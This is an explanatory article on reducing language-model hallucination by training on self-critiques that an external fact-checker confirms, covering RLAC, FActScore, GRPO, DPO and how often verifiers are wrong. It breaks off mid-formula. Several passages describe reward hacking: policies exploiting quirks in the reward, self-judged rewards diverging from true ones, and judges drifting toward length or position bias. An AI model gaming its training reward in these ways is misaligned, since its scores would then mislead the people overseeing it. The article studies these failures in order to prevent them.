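# Self-critique checked by an external verifier as a training reward against hallucination

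## The idea and the background it needs

Language models sometimes present falsehoods fluently as fact, which researchers call hallucination. One way to reduce it is to train the model on criticism that has been checked by something outside the model. The model that writes the answers is called the generator. A critic reads each answer and writes a critique, which identifies a suspected error. An external verifier then determines whether the error exists, using a source outside both models, such as an encyclopedia or a web search. The reward is verifier-gated, meaning that the critique affects it only through the verifier's verdict. The critic can be a separate language model, but if it is the generator itself or starts as a copy of it, the scheme is a form of self-critique.

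*RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator and a critic that start from the same model. The critic's instructions include a four-sentence example biography of Albert Einstein, whose second sentence says he was born in New York City. The critic should reply with a reason (Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany), the sentence number, and the wrong claim in eight words or fewer. In training, a program first checks that the sentence makes the claim the critic attributes to it, so the critic gets no reward for inventing claims that aren't in the text. The program then checks the claim against Wikipedia. Here the birthplace is wrong, so the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator 0.

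Suppose the critic had instead disputed the third sentence, which credits Einstein with the theory of relativity. Wikipedia supports that sentence, so the rewards would be reversed, with 0 for the critic and 1 for the generator, even though the biography would still place his birth in New York. A reward of 1 for the generator therefore shows only that an accusation failed, not that the answer is true, and the scheme depends heavily on how well the critic chooses which claim to dispute. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the critic chose better after training. Given a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, it at first disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it disputed the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, on the grounds that the prayer took place in a church hall.

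### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. If the user supplies a document, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says a company exceeded analysts' expectations when the news article says it missed them. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the supplied text can neither confirm nor refute. Many questions come with no text, and the usual test is then whether the answer matches facts about the world. For example, an answer that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong because Jon Fosse won it.

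Liu and colleagues bring these cases under one definition. The evaluator first fixes a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the public record) and a policy *P* for conflicts between sources. The answer *y* to a prompt *x* then breaks down into a set of claims *C(y)*, and a truth function *T* marks each claim true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false:

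$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : \; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

The policy alone can decide the verdict. If a supplied passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and the model replies that a fictional character has no real address, the reply contradicts the passage but is true of the real world. The value "unknown" also matters, because Liu and colleagues do not count an unknown claim as a hallucination. The Wikipedia check in *RLAC* returns only true or false, so it must assign one of the two even to a claim that Wikipedia doesn't address.

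*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower meaning, which distinguishes hallucination from factual error and measures it against the model's training data and the user's input. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The distinction matters in practice because a model that declines to answer when unsure hallucinates less without knowing any more. But a verifier that consults an encyclopedia cannot check claims against the training data. A reward based on it penalises outdated and invented claims alike, so the wider meaning fits these training schemes better.

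Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A student who gets no marks for a blank answer will guess, and a model graded the same way does too. If they are right, changing what earns reward is a sensible way to try to reduce hallucination.

### Why open-ended answers are hard to reward

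A program can grade a sum by comparing it with the one correct result, but "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma" has no single reference answer because many different texts would be acceptable. Most attempts also mix true and false claims. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample that correctly gives Ma's birthplace as Paris but describes him as a flutist (he is a cellist) and Lang Lang as a violinist (he is a pianist).

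The reward has to combine all of this into one number. It could be 1 only for answers without any error, but such answers may be very rare at the start of training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested MiMo-7B on 100 biography prompts before training it. About 19% of its individual claims were supported, and only 1% of its responses were free of error. The alternative is to reward factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, which FActScore estimates automatically. This gives partial credit, but a model can raise its score by leaving out claims it is less sure of.

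Human checking would be more reliable, but it is slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues cite figures of about nine minutes for a professional to fact-check one biography and about $2,000 to check 505 biographies. Reinforcement learning requires checking many thousands of answers.

### How a language model learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Training samples answers from the policy, scores each with a reward *r(x, y)*, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This doesn't require anyone to write example answers for the model to imitate.

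Pursued without limit, this tends to go wrong. The policy finds quirks of the reward and exploits them, raising the score without improving what the score should measure, which is reward hacking. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use:

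$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the distance between the new model and the old. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty also preserves variety, since a model trained on reward alone may end up giving a single high-scoring answer.

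Two update rules recur in work on factuality. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt it samples a group of *G* answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives answer *i* the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely; a clipping rule limits the size of each step, and the KL penalty enters the loss directly. The older standard method, PPO, estimates its baseline with a second network of about the same size as the policy. GRPO gets the baseline from the group and saves that cost.

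If the verifier confirms an error in three of four biographies of one person, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The biography that passes gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If two pass, the advantages are +1 for those and −1 for the others. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the rewards provide no training signal, which is a serious problem when only flawless answers can earn a reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger on prompts where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small there.

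Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the rule of Rafailov and colleagues. It needs only pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Let $\rho(y)$ be an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model. DPO then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y^+) - \log \rho(y^-)]\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when $\rho$ grows for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get more weight, and $\beta$ again governs how far the model may move. Rafailov and colleagues derived the rule from the penalised objective above, so that the pull towards the starting model is already inside it.

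*RLAC* trains both of its models with DPO. For the generator, the preferred answers are those that pass the check, and the rejected answers are those with a confirmed error. Wu and colleagues chose DPO mainly for simplicity and stability, and note that GRPO or PPO could replace it.

### Two simpler rewards

A verifier-gated critique combines two designs that researchers have also tried separately. One, which takes fewer resources, uses the model's own judgement, or another signal from its outputs, as the reward. This reward can rise while the answers get worse. In *RLSR* (2025), a model judged its own solutions to a number puzzle, and with some wordings of the judging prompt, the reward it gave itself diverged from the true reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two related signals under prolonged training. Rewarding the model's certainty led to collapse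 in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority of its own answers worked only for models specialised in mathematics; a general model improved for a while on science questions, then converged on a single output after about 500 steps.

The other design, exhaustive checking, relies entirely on the external verifier. It splits each answer into atomic claims, short statements that carry one fact each, and verifies them all. Tian and colleagues turned such checks into DPO pairs and report that the resulting model had a 58% lower rate of factual error in biographies than Llama-2-chat, a conventionally trained model of the same size. The weakness is the number of verifications, since every claim needs its own in every answer that training samples. Wu and colleagues count about 17 atomic claims in a four-sentence biography and about 30 in one of eight sentences.

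When self-critique is combined with an external verifier, the critic selects the claims to check, and the verifier compares them with an outside source to determine whether they are right. A critic with poor judgement wastes checks and lets errors through, but a true claim is penalized only if the verifier also errs.

### A short history

Critics were first trained to help people evaluate model output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries, and human labellers with this help found about 50% more flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the approach to computer code. Their critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist, a fault that later work used a verifier to screen out. Gou, Shao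 and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, let a model consult a search engine or run code while criticising its own answer, without any training. Without the tools, self-correction brought modest gains or did harm. Factuality tuning developed separately. Tian and colleagues (2023) ranked sampled answers by their factual precision, and *FLAME* (2024) built its preference pairs in a similar way, comparing all 45 pairings of ten biographies per person. *RLAC* (November 2025) combined these lines of work by training the critic as an opponent and having an external check confirm the errors it reported. Work on trained critics has since spread to tasks that have no such check. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a judge model to score a critique together with the revision that follows it.

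## What a model's own critique is worth without an outside check

A model critiquing its own output can miss a real error or report one that doesn't exist. Without a verifier to screen out false reports, both mistakes enter the reward uncorrected.

Suppose the generator earns 1 whenever its own critique finds no fault and 0 otherwise. Let *m* be the share of flawed answers that the critic passes (its misses) and *f* the share of sound answers that it faults (its false alarms). A sound answer then earns 1 − *f* on average and a flawed one earns *m*, so being right is worth

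$$(1 - f) - m$$

This gap is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that tosses a coin. It is also 0 for a critic that approves every answer, even if 90% of the answers are right and the critic is therefore 90% accurate. If the gap is below 0, training favours wrong answers.

The two errors also affect the generator differently. Misses reward it for falsehoods, while false alarms penalize it for true statements, a penalty it can avoid by saying less. The gap is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or always the same. Scattered misses mostly weaken the signal. But if the critic passes a particular falsehood every time, that falsehood always earns the full reward, and training makes it more common.

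### The early evidence

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, had GPT-4 propose a solution to a puzzle and then judge it in a separate query. If GPT-4 approved the solution, the process stopped. Otherwise, its criticism and all the earlier attempts were added to the prompt for another try, for up to 15 rounds. The puzzles came from four domains, with 100 instances of each, and a program could mark every solution right or wrong.

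In three of the four domains, the loop did worse than GPT-4's first guess. The largest drop was in graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. The share of problems solved there fell from 16% to 2%. In the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, it fell from 5% to 3%. In Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking task with disguised vocabulary, it fell from 4% to zero. In Blocksworld, the same task in plain words, it rose from 40% to 55%.

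False alarms explain most of the damage. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and passed 25 of 382 invalid ones. It therefore approved about 4% of valid colourings and 6.5% of invalid ones. Although its overall accuracy was 72.4%, a reward based on these verdicts would have slightly favoured wrong colourings. Its written criticisms were also unreliable, typically claiming that an edge joined two points of the same colour when none did. GPT-4 invented edges for 256 of 500 test colourings, including 72 of the 100 that Stechly and colleagues had built to be correct. In the planning tasks, it often misjudged whether the conditions for an action were met.

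When a program judged the answers, the loop solved 38% of the colourings and 60% of the Blocksworld problems, even though the program told GPT-4 only that an attempt was wrong. Asking the same question up to 15 times without feedback did about as well (40% and 68%). Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from enough guesses and a reliable verdict. In Blocksworld, however, the share solved rose to 87% when the program named the first faulty step, so criticism can help a lot if it is correct.

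Gou and colleagues made a similar comparison on factual questions rather than puzzles. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 500 questions from each of three datasets and revised its answers up to three times. In one condition it searched Google for evidence, and in the other it wrote the "evidence" itself. With search, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose by 7.7 points. Without search, it rose by 2.3 points, and for an older model, text-davinci-003, it didn't rise.

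They also asked ChatGPT to judge whether its own answers were true. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its verdicts were right 54.0% of the time. Only 40.9% of the answers were correct, so rejecting all of them would have been right 59.1% of the time. On TriviaQA its verdicts were right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% for approving every answer. The model's confidence was still somewhat informative, since on HotpotQA right answers scored higher than wrong ones about 71% of the time. With search, its verdicts were right 76.5% of the time on HotpotQA and 88.2% on TriviaQA.

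### What newer models have changed

GPT-4's puzzle scores are old and provide little evidence about the limits of current models. GPT-4 did poorly partly because it had to give a verdict immediately. When Stechly and colleagues had it reason step by step first, its accuracy in judging Game of 24 solutions rose from 87.0% to 98.8%, and the self-critique loop solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%. Reasoning models now work this way by default. However, step-by-step reasoning did not fix graph colouring, where false alarms fell from 96% to 60% but the loop solved no problems.

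Developers can also train the critic. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to alternate the steps of a mathematical solution with critiques of those steps. After supervised training on critiques written by GPT-5, the model accepted 98.8% of right final answers but caught only 11.4% of wrong ones. Reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the share of wrong answers it caught to 21.2%, and adding a reward for critiques whose final verdict was correct raised it to 42.6%. DeepSeek found that DeepSeekMath-V2, its model for mathematical proofs, also overrated its own work.

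The rates that Stechly and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report translate into the reward gap as follows.

| Critic and task | Wrong answers passed (*m*) | Right answers faulted (*f*) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | −0.02 |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 0.69 |
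| 1.5B model, mathematics, no critique reward | 78.8% | 4.3% | 0.17 |
| 1.5B model, mathematics, with critique reward | 57.4% | 10.2% | 0.32 |

GPT-4 mostly raised false alarms on the tasks where it failed, whereas the small trained model mostly missed errors. Training nearly doubled the small model's gap, but it used an answer key, which is an outside signal. The result also comes from one training run of one small model.

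### The case for doing without an outside check

A training method that needs neither an answer key nor an encyclopedia would apply almost anywhere, and some evidence suggests such a method can work.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-8B without any outside signal. The model writes four answers to each prompt and judges each pair of answers four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward is essentially its share of wins. Each judgement earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking from all the judgements and −1 if it contradicts that ranking. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, the model's length-corrected win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for judging, it reached only 54.5%, which suggests that training both roles together, answering and judging, helps.

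The method needed controls for length and position bias. When Ou and colleagues removed the length control, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few iterations. Without position swapping, the judge came to prefer whichever answer was second. A larger problem for reducing hallucination is that Ou and colleagues measured only preferences between texts, not factual accuracy. The judge is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own judgments, so the reward doesn't discourage it from accepting a false claim that it accepts consistently.

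*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFY, a method that directly targets hallucination. The model answers a factual question, answers a second question that probes the first (such as a rephrasing or a question about something the answer implies), and then answers the original again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, it abstains. Altinisik and colleagues trained models on written records of this procedure and left false answers out of the training loss so that the models wouldn't learn them.

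After training, Gemma-2-9B answered 10.0% of TriviaQA questions wrongly, down from 22.0%, and 74.7% correctly, down from 77.0%. The trained model refused 4.5% of questions that the original had answered correctly, so the net drop of 2.3 points slightly understates the loss. The tradeoff is still good. Training a model simply to refuse questions it had previously got wrong gave a much worse one, cutting wrong answers to 6.9% but correct ones to 64.3%. Sampling several answers and abstaining when they disagreed, which requires no training, came closer, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% correct.

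VeriFY needs no outside check after training, but during training a stronger model wrote the probing questions and judged consistency, and reference answers determined which records to keep. It also covers only short factual questions, so it leaves open how well a model could check thirty claims in a biography. One side result does favour self-critique. Gemma-2-9B hardly abstained when Altinisik and colleagues trained it on records from a Qwen model, which suggests that uncertainty is partly specific to each model and that a critic from another family may not be uncertain about the same claims. Some later schemes base the reward on signs of uncertainty in the model's internal features.

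*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures on self-judgement. Its agents carry out household, shopping and laboratory tasks in simulated environments. Each agent writes a strategy, acts on it, and then flags the steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped. Over the first 50 training steps, the agent's agreement with GPT-5.5 about which steps to flag rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, and the share of bad steps it found rose from 74.1% to 89.2%. About a fifth of its flags were wrong both before and after, but the published rates imply that the share of good steps it wrongly flagged fell from about 30% to 10%. The share of wrong flags stayed level because bad steps also became rarer, falling by the same estimate from roughly 62% of all steps to 31%.

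The flags had little effect on the reward, though. Each one subtracted 0.1, while completing the task earned up to 1 from the environment. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the shopping benchmark, this penalty raised the success rate from 64.6% to 73.4%. When Xue and colleagues increased the penalty to 1.0, success fell to 61.8%, below the result without self-judgement. Self-critique added useful detail to the outside signal here, but it did harm when its penalty was as large as the reward for completing the task.

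Xu and colleagues tried a similar idea, using their model's critiques as a dense reward, which scores each step and not just the final answer. They found no robust gain from the version they tested. Writing the critiques didn't improve the solutions at test time either, and the model got 48.4% of problems right on the first attempt with them and 48.5% without.

### Why agreement with oneself is weak evidence

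A critic copied from the generator starts out treating the same claims as true. If the generator writes a falsehood because it has learned it, the critic has learned it too and will probably approve it. They then agree for a reason unrelated to whether the claim is true.

A critic's approval is more informative the more often it approves right answers than wrong ones. Before training with a critique reward, Xu and colleagues' critic approved 95.7% of right answers and 78.8% of wrong ones. At those rates, an answer with an even chance of being right has only about a 55% chance once the critic approves it. After training with the reward, the figure is about 61%. Asking the critic again adds less information than it seems to, because each new verdict comes from the same parameters and tends to repeat the same mistakes.

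This argument applies only to hallucinations that are settled beliefs. Others are slips that the model wouldn't repeat if the question were reworded, and a self-critic can catch those. VeriFY gives a rough idea of the proportions. Across the four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, training reduced the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA to between about a third and two thirds of its original level. Some of the remaining errors may be slips that the method missed, but many are probably mistakes that the model makes consistently. The training included no such cases, because Altinisik and colleagues discarded every record in which the model was consistently wrong.

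Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse. Rewarding a model for answers its own critic approves first removes the errors the critic can detect. The remaining errors are increasingly falsehoods that both the model and its critic accept, and the reward keeps reinforcing them. The critic's measured accuracy on the original model's answers can then seem reasonable even as the critic becomes less useful as a reward.

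### Is recognising an error easier than avoiding it?

Defenders of self-critique often argue that a critic needn't know more than the generator, because checking is easier than producing. In computer science, it is well known that for many problems, confirming a solution takes far less work than finding one. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this carries over to language models, which they think may be doing something closer to retrieval than to computation. GPT-4's failure at checking graph colourings supports their doubt, since the check only requires looking at each edge once. In the Game of 24, however, the defenders' argument held once the model carried out the check step by step, so the advantage seems to be real where a procedure exists and the model follows it.

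The value of a model's own critique of factual claims depends on where the evidence is. A critic can compare a summary with the article it summarises, or detect that a biography has its subject graduating before being born. In both cases the critic has all the evidence it needs in the text, and the generator may have made the error only because it was attending to something else. The agents in *StraTA* also had the evidence available, since they judged their steps using the whole record of the episode. Search gives a critic a similar advantage, because a finished claim supplies the names and dates to look up.

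The advantage mostly disappears when the critic has to rely on memory. A model needs much the same knowledge to recognise that an answer names the wrong person as it does to name the right one. Gou and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT named Darryl Keen as chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, an English county. A search showed that he had left the post in July 2021. Nothing in the question or the answer hinted at this, so rereading them wouldn't have helped. If the model's critique had expressed doubt about Keen, that would have been a useful reason to search, but its approval would have been a poor reason to reward the answer.

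## How an external verifier decides whether a claim is true

The search that exposed the mistake about Hertfordshire's fire chief is only one step in an external check. Before searching, the verifier needs a single claim that makes sense by itself. After the search, a model or a program compares the claim with the results. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong verdict, and the reward then depends on that verdict.

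### From answer to verdict

The check starts by splitting the text into individual claims, because a sentence usually contains several. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues counted 4.4 facts in the average sentence of a ChatGPT biography, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. They used another model, InstructGPT, to split each sentence into atomic claims. Human annotators then revised its output, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

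The claim must also make sense out of context. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which can't be checked without knowing what "this" refers to. A filter for such statements removed about 42% of the examples they collected from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. In *NewsBench*, a benchmark of answers about news and politics, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) keep a claim only if it stands alone, is specific enough to check, makes a single assertion and preserves the meaning of the original answer. Their verifier also receives the date of the answer, because the truth of a claim about who holds an office can change from month to month.

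The verifier then retrieves evidence about the claim. FActScore divides the subject's Wikipedia page into short passages and picks the five that best match the claim. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph (a database of structured facts).

Finally, a language model or a fixed rule compares the claim with the evidence. Xie and colleagues use three verdicts: supported, contradictory and unverified. In their example, an answer says that Ted Thompson, an American football executive, was born on April 17, 1953. The evidence gives January 17, so the claim is contradictory. The answer also calls him a coach, which is unverified because the evidence describes him as a player and executive but doesn't rule out coaching.

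Many verifiers return only two verdicts, so their designers must decide which one to give a claim that the evidence doesn't cover. FActScore counts such a claim as unsupported. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which checks claims against the pages they cite, gives a score of 0 whether the page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves it uncertain. The verifier in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) looks only for contradictions, so it passes a claim that no retrieved page mentions. A third verdict would avoid the choice, but people apply it inconsistently. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual hallucination benchmark, the neutral label caused most of the disagreements between annotators.

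Treating unsupported claims as false penalises a model for true claims about obscure subjects, while rejecting only contradicted claims rewards it for inventions too obscure for any page to contradict. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support and searched the whole web for them. Three were true, including one that gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. *RLAC* reuses FActScore's checking component, so it probably penalises some true claims in the same way.

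### Factual precision

Checking every claim in an answer gives its factual precision. If *C(y)* is the set of atomic claims in answer *y* and *K* is the knowledge source, then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|C(y)|}\sum_{c \in C(y)} \mathbb{1}[\,K \text{ supports } c\,]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts it answers, leaving out refusals.

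In an example from Min and colleagues, a sentence states that Ylona Garcia appeared in three television programmes, one of them *ASAP*, short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party*. The sentence yields eight claims. Wikipedia supports four: that she has appeared on television, that she appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a television show, and what the name stands for. It doesn't support the two claims that she appeared in the other programmes. The last two claims, that those programmes are television shows, are labelled irrelevant because they matter only if she appeared in them. The published totals include irrelevant claims in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4/8 (0.50) rather than 4/6 (0.67).

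The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, repeats these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit them fairly well. Even there, about 70% of the disagreements between two annotators were over debatable questions, such as whether Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, "was a producer".

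### The noise that splitting adds

Overlapping claims also distort the score. Wu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor with versatile talent in music and film. It could plausibly be split into seven claims: that he is a singer, an actor, a Hong Kong singer, a Hong Kong actor, a renowned Hong Kong singer, a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor, and versatile. The first six largely repeat one another, but exhaustive checking verifies and counts each one.

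If all seven claims are true and the biography adds one false claim about his birthplace, its factual precision is 7/8, or 88%. If the six overlapping claims counted as one, it would be 2/3, or 67%. Repetition can also magnify an error. If "Hong Kong" were wrong, that single mistake would make four of the seven claims false. The score therefore depends partly on how the splitting model divides a sentence, and two equally accurate answers can earn different rewards.

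A verifier-gated critique avoids this problem because the reward depends on one named claim, no matter how many others a program could extract from the same sentence. Chen and colleagues avoid it by having the verifier compare the whole answer with the retrieved pages in one pass, which also gives two to four times the throughput of a method that splits answers into claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, check whole sentences and mark a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is. This removes the splitting errors but can't give partial credit.

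### What different verifiers can see

A fixed encyclopedia is cheap to search and gives the same evidence every time, which makes rewards reproducible. Live web search covers much more, including recent events, but a thorough search is expensive. DeepFact-Eval, a verifier that Huang and colleagues built for research reports, searches, summarises the documents it finds, asks follow-up questions about each one, and repeats this if the evidence is still insufficient. With GPT-4.1, it costs $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

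One RLAC run with eight-sentence biographies made 76,800 verification calls, which would cost about $89,000 at $1.16 each. Chen and colleagues reduce the cost of verification by collecting up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. The verifier then retrieves passages only from those pages, which may not cover an unexpected claim because the researchers choose them before the model writes its answer.

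If the user supplies documents, the verifier has an easier task because it only has to check whether they support the claim, not whether the claim is true. This suits summaries, but a false claim can pass if it repeats an error in the documents.

All of these verifiers use outside evidence, but a language model usually reads it and gives the verdict, so the model's own beliefs can influence the result. In an example from Min and colleagues, one of their verifiers marked the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as supported even though a passage called him Canadian, apparently because it associated his name with Nigeria. If the verifier and the generator share such an association, the check can miss the same errors that self-critique misses.

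Evidence still makes a large difference. Min and colleagues used F1 to measure how well ChatGPT identified unsupported claims. F1 combines the share of its "unsupported" verdicts that were right with the share of unsupported claims it found. On biographies written by InstructGPT, F1 was 40.0 without retrieval and 87.5 with it. In 70% of the 30 wrong verdicts they examined from the retrieval setup, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and in 17% other passages had distracted the model. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) finds that how the evidence is arranged in the prompt also affects accuracy.

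A verifier is fully external only if neither the evidence nor the verdict depends on a language model. Running code comes close to this. In RLAC's programming experiments, the critic proposes a test input, and a program runs both the generator's code and a reference solution on it. If the outputs differ, the test has exposed an error. No model judges the result, but a model wrote the reference solutions, which Wu and colleagues kept only if they passed the dataset's existing tests. For factual claims, a program could compare a date of birth with an entry in a knowledge graph. Such lookups are fast and consistent, but few claims in a biography correspond to a single database field.

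| Verifier | What it can see | What gives the verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encyclopedia | Articles in one source, with gaps for obscure subjects | Usually a language model | Low per claim |
| Live web search | Most public information, including recent events | Language model, often over several searches | $0.21 to $1.16 per claim in DeepFact-Eval |
| Web pages collected in advance | Up to ten pages per prompt in Chen and colleagues' method | Language model | One model call per answer |
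| Supplied documents | Only those documents | Language model | Low if the documents are short |
| Database lookup or running code | One database entry or one test | Fixed rule | Very low |

### How often automatic fact-checkers are wrong

Verifiers are most reliable when they have the relevant text. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), two people judging whether a passage supported a fact agreed 92% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with them only slightly less often. Verifiers do less well on harder collections such as LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets of claims and documents. The best verifiers that Xie and colleagues compared on it reached a balanced accuracy of about 75%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score 50%.

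Some of the errors counted against verifiers are mistakes in the benchmarks. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples and found wrong labels on 6.7% and ambiguity in another 9.1%. After they corrected or removed these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two verdicts, rose from 76.0 to 86.0. However, they inspected only cases where at least one verifier had disagreed with the label. Any mistake the verifiers shared with the original annotators would have stayed in the benchmark, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

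Checking claims against the open web is harder, for people as well as models. On NewsBench, fact-checkers had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, such as one that "most states" hold a certain view of the UN Security Council. Senior experts settled the disputed cases. The automatic verifier, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with web search, scored a macro F1 of 0.69 against the resulting labels.

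The verifier was much more reliable when it called a claim true than when it called one false. The published averages imply that the experts agreed with about nine in ten of its "true" verdicts but only about half of its "false" ones. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that the verifier had called false and the experts true, and found that 60% contained an error or a real ambiguity. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Including these cases, Wilde and colleagues consider about 85% of the "false" verdicts correct or defensible. They report no similar review of claims that both the verifier and the experts had called true.

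Claims in research reports are the hardest to verify. SAFE, an earlier method that splits answers into claims and judges them from Google search snippets, was right on 55.9% of claims in Huang and colleagues' benchmark. The published rates imply that about 61% of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would have been more accurate. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported claims because methods that rely on snippets often default to "unsupported" when a search fails. DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents, was right on 83.4% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5.

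Some verifiers are too lenient. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, as a verifier on the same benchmark. It approved 98.9% of the supported claims, but the published rates imply that it also approved about 78% of the unsupported ones. Overall accuracy does not show which kind of mistake a verifier or a self-critic makes, so anyone choosing a verifier for training needs separate error rates for true and false claims.

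Human labels are also imperfect. Huang and colleagues gave specialists with PhD-level expertise a set of claims to check, with some claims whose answers were already known hidden among them. The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable verifiers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a model with fact-checking tools picked the more accurate of two long answers more often than human annotators did. People seem to be better at judging an argument with its evidence than at finding the evidence themselves.

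### How often a confirmed error is real

For a verifier-gated reward, the key figure is the share of confirmed errors that are real, which depends on the claims as well as the verifier. Let *p* be the share of accused claims that are truly false, and suppose the verifier is right with probability *a* on both true and false claims. The share of its confirmations that are correct is then

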